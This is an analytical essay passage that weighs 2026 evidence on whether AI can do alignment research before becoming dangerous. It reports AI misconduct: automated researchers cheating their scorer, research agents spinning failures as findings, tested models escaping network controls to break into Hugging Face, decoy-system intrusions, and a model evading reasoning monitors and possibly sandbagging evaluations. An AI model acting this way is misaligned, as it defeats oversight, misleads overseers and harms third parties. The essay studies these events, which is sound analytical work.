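The most direct evidence about usefulness comes from alignment research, which Yudkowsky considered one of the worst jobs to give an AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to rid small language models of ten faults, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinions, stating falsehoods under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

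Five automated researchers worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. They could read one another's results, but the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfection a method closed. If a model gave good answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing half the gap on each of two tests scores 0.5, but closing 90% on one and 10% on the other scores 0.3.

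For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

They also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The winning automated method was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

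A critic would have predicted something like this, since Shah was already suggesting in 2021 that harmless AIs could do specific pieces of alignment work. A defender could also have predicted it, because Yudkowsky objected that Shah's examples wouldn't be enough and expected the worst problems not to appear in weak systems. All ten faults do appear in weak systems, and researchers already had public tests for them.

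The result is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's statement that it was "just not plausible" for narrow AI to do alignment research better than people. A defender can reply that Opus 4.8 isn't narrow and that finding training recipes isn't the kind of research he meant. That reply is fair as long as "alignment research" still means what it meant in 2021, rather than whatever AI hasn't yet done safely.

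Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to what critics hope for. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of AI ability (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 tried more than fifty sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the early version to 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

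So a weaker AI can help make a stronger one behave, as Carlsmith's plan requires. But two points on an index is a small step, the early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The experiment also didn't test the larger step from an AI that can't kill everyone to one that can, where a defender of the claim would expect such methods to fail.

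The automated researchers also relied on a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Even if the AIs doing the research were honest, they might produce a convincing safety assessment with errors that neither they nor their human colleagues noticed. Developers would then build the next AI believing they had aligned it.

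The automated researchers proposed 1,601 methods, 39 of which involved cheating. In most of these cases they resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. Nobody knows how much cheating went undetected, though Chen and colleagues say their automated researchers weren't trying hard to hide it.

### The same AI without a score

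Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

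The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents proposed sensible ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as discoveries. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they finished with time left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and when the reviews were bad, they usually added caveats and carried on.

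Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written both. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all of the same problems appeared.

A defender would say that saving the world requires the sort of judgement the agents lacked, so AI is still far from useful enough to do it. A critic could agree but point out that Christiano expects early AIs to work in teams with people and to practise on small tasks with quick feedback, while these agents had no team and no score.

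The result is more awkward for Ngo, who imagined an AI that was excellent at science for a few days but lost track of what it was doing after a week. The agents did drift away from their instructions within six days, but they weren't excellent at science before that. If an AI must be able to manage a long project to do important research, people who want that research may have to give it one of the abilities it would need to take over the world.

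The two studies suggest that the critics' best chance is to turn as much of alignment as possible into problems that can be scored reliably. They don't show how much of it people can turn into such problems. Both describe the AIs of mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer ones.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Mathematics has the most reliable scores. When Yudkowsky told Ngo he was "pretty fine with" the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ended, the problem was more than 160 years old. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof the next day. Lean is a language for writing proofs that computers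 can check.

Alpöge chose the general approach, but he says Claude often "outpaced" him and made advances using mathematics he hadn't mastered. Progress had been quick. Anthropic says that earlier in the year Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis and produced only a lesser result as a by-product.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a historic achievement, but it isn't pivotal, because a careless AI developer can ignore it. Arbital had already listed proving the hypothesis as an example of a non-pivotal achievement, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications.

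Both sides can therefore accept the result without changing their minds. Yudkowsky deserves a little credit for distinguishing in advance between proving theorems and designing microscopic machines, since AI has now proved theorems but shown no sign of designing such machines. But he had said only that he could accept such a proof and did not predict one, and few of his critics would have expected AI to design the machines first.

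The proof shows that people can sometimes trust an AI's work without understanding it. The formal version runs to about 17 million lines, and no human fully understands it yet. In point 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky infers that people can't check an AI's work from the premise that the AI knows something they don't. The proof is a counterexample to that inference. Formal checking helps less with alignment, because Lean can check a proof only after somebody has stated exactly what it should prove, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will not kill us" precisely enough.

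### Hacking before research

The main evidence about danger comes from computer security. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then unreleased, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections that it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026).

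A model at this level can hack many well-protected systems unaided, so it resembles one of Yudkowsky's examples in point 3, an AI that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Astra is already hazardous, but it has done nothing pivotal, so it is not yet useful enough for a pivotal act. A defender of the claim would expect the hazard to come first.

But a system can be hazardous without being able to kill everyone. Suppose that Astra is at 30 on a scale of capability, and that AI becomes able to carry out a pivotal act at 60. If it becomes able to cause a catastrophe at 40, the defender is right, and if it does so at 80, the critic is. In either case, we would now see a system that can do some damage but can't save the world. No harm or benefit observed so far has come close to ending the world or being pivotal, so the record doesn't show where either threshold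 lies.

A better test is GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November in two versions, Astra and the lighter Sol. Both are at the Critical level for hacking. In an internal test with known browser flaws, Astra took control of the target in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Yet only GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's "High" level for helping to improve AI systems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

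Sol is therefore almost as good at hacking as the larger model but falls short of it at AI research. A critic needs the opposite, an AI that becomes good at research first and at hacking later or not at all. Sol's results are probably the best recent evidence for the defender, though they are far from conclusive. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's own labels for different things, and nobody has shown that they are equally hard to reach. The AI research tests also measure tasks such as speeding up training, which isn't the same as making AI safe.

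Suppose someone was undecided between the defender and the critic, and thought that this order was 80% likely if the defender was right and 50% likely if the critic was right. She should now be about 62% confident that the defender is right.

A critic can also point out that people use the same skill for defence. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model at the Critical level, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has started releasing fixes. OpenAI also reported 304 critical findings about Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, and proposed repairs.

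If people repair flaws faster than attackers find them, the danger threshold will rise, as Kulveit hoped, because an AI will have to be more capable to cause a catastrophe. But the defenders' head start depended on OpenAI's decision to give the model only to a small group of vetted customers, and a careless competitor might not restrict access.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, which were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This went against the goals of the tasks OpenAI had given them. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

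A defender would expect AIs with unintended goals to do harm once they were able to, long before any of them could save the world. A critic who expects gradual progress would also predict early warnings and smaller disasters. The break-in fits both views, but some of its details fit one better than the other.

S.K. argued that a hostile AI might behave well until it was strong enough to win. Some AI models have broken the rules and been caught, even though they were too weak to take over the world. This gives critics some reason to hope that weak AIs will misbehave clumsily enough for developers to learn from it. It doesn't rule out more patient AIs, because investigators would have found no misbehavior from them.

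The timing is better for the defender. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the break-in, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Kulveit expected sensible developers to see an AI behaving badly and stop to find out why. In this case the behaviour could have been seen in May, but nobody stopped it before July.

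OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring, as The National CIO Review reports in *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Critics can reasonably say that people learn from small disasters in this way, but such learning helps only if the disasters stay small until people have learned enough.

Outsiders have checked only part of this story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of what happened in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

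### Weak or well guarded?

Much of the other evidence also comes from the companies that built the models. Two of the three people who tested the automated alignment researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and OpenAI rates its own models. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A company may want to avoid regulation by playing down a danger, or attract customers by playing up an ability, and a high rating for hacking could both invite regulation and attract customers. The study by Kirgis and colleagues and the checks on the Riemann proof are more independent.

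A more basic difficulty is that a safe record doesn't show why a system was safe. After the break-in, OpenAI tested whether Astra would enter forbidden systems when its task was difficult. Astra kept to its task, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests run without the usual safeguards, according to The National CIO Review. Astra is the better hacker, so weakness can't explain why it behaved better. Perhaps OpenAI's new training worked, or Astra recognised that it was being tested.

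That second possibility is a growing problem. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is being evaluated, and in some tests it is better at evading programs that monitor its reasoning. Mowshowitz noticed that its scores on OpenAI's high-level biology tests had fallen slightly, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. His best guess is that the model did badly because it recognised that it was being tested. If he is right, people could mistake a dangerous AI for a weak one, as defenders fear. But other outside evaluators got mixed or poor results, so the model may not have improved much at biology.

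Safeguards also make AI look less useful than it is. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that Astra's protections might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The company tightened its restrictions again for GPT-6.2, and Infobae reports that both versions are less helpful than GPT-6 Astra with the security work that OpenAI permits. These systems could therefore do at least as much, good or bad, as people have seen them do, and possibly more.

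### Results that would favour one side

The best evidence for critics would be an AI that was plainly harmless and still good at open-ended research. To test a model for harmlessness, experts could retrain it and try to make it hack computers or help design weapons. If they failed, Kirgis and colleagues could give it an unpublished question about alignment. Writing a paper that the original authors wanted to accept wouldn't be a pivotal act, but it would show that research ability can develop without the dangerous abilities. If this happened repeatedly with harder questions, the order in which defenders expect these abilities to develop would start to look wrong.

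Researchers could also repeat the Sonnet 5 experiment with a much larger gap in capability between the two models. They could secretly train some faults into the stronger model, let the weaker one look for them, and then train the stronger one further to see whether the faults that had been fixed came back. Lasting fixes would favour the critics, while fixes that passed every test and then failed as the model became more capable would be the failure Yudkowsky predicts.

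Defenders of the claim would have a stronger case if the next few models became much more dangerous while authors kept rejecting the models' research. Infobae reports that outside testers found no model could break into a fully protected target, and that the 15 hardest challenges in their evaluation of GPT-6.2 remained unsolved. If a later model solved most of the 15 but still couldn't make progress on an open research question, models would look much closer to being dangerous than to being able to do such research.

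The same challenges could produce evidence for the critics. Testers could update the targets every year with the repairs AI had helped people make, then try the newest models on them. If the models broke into fewer targets each year even as they improved at everything else, the world's defences would be improving faster than the models' ability to break them, and harmless AIs would have more time to become useful.
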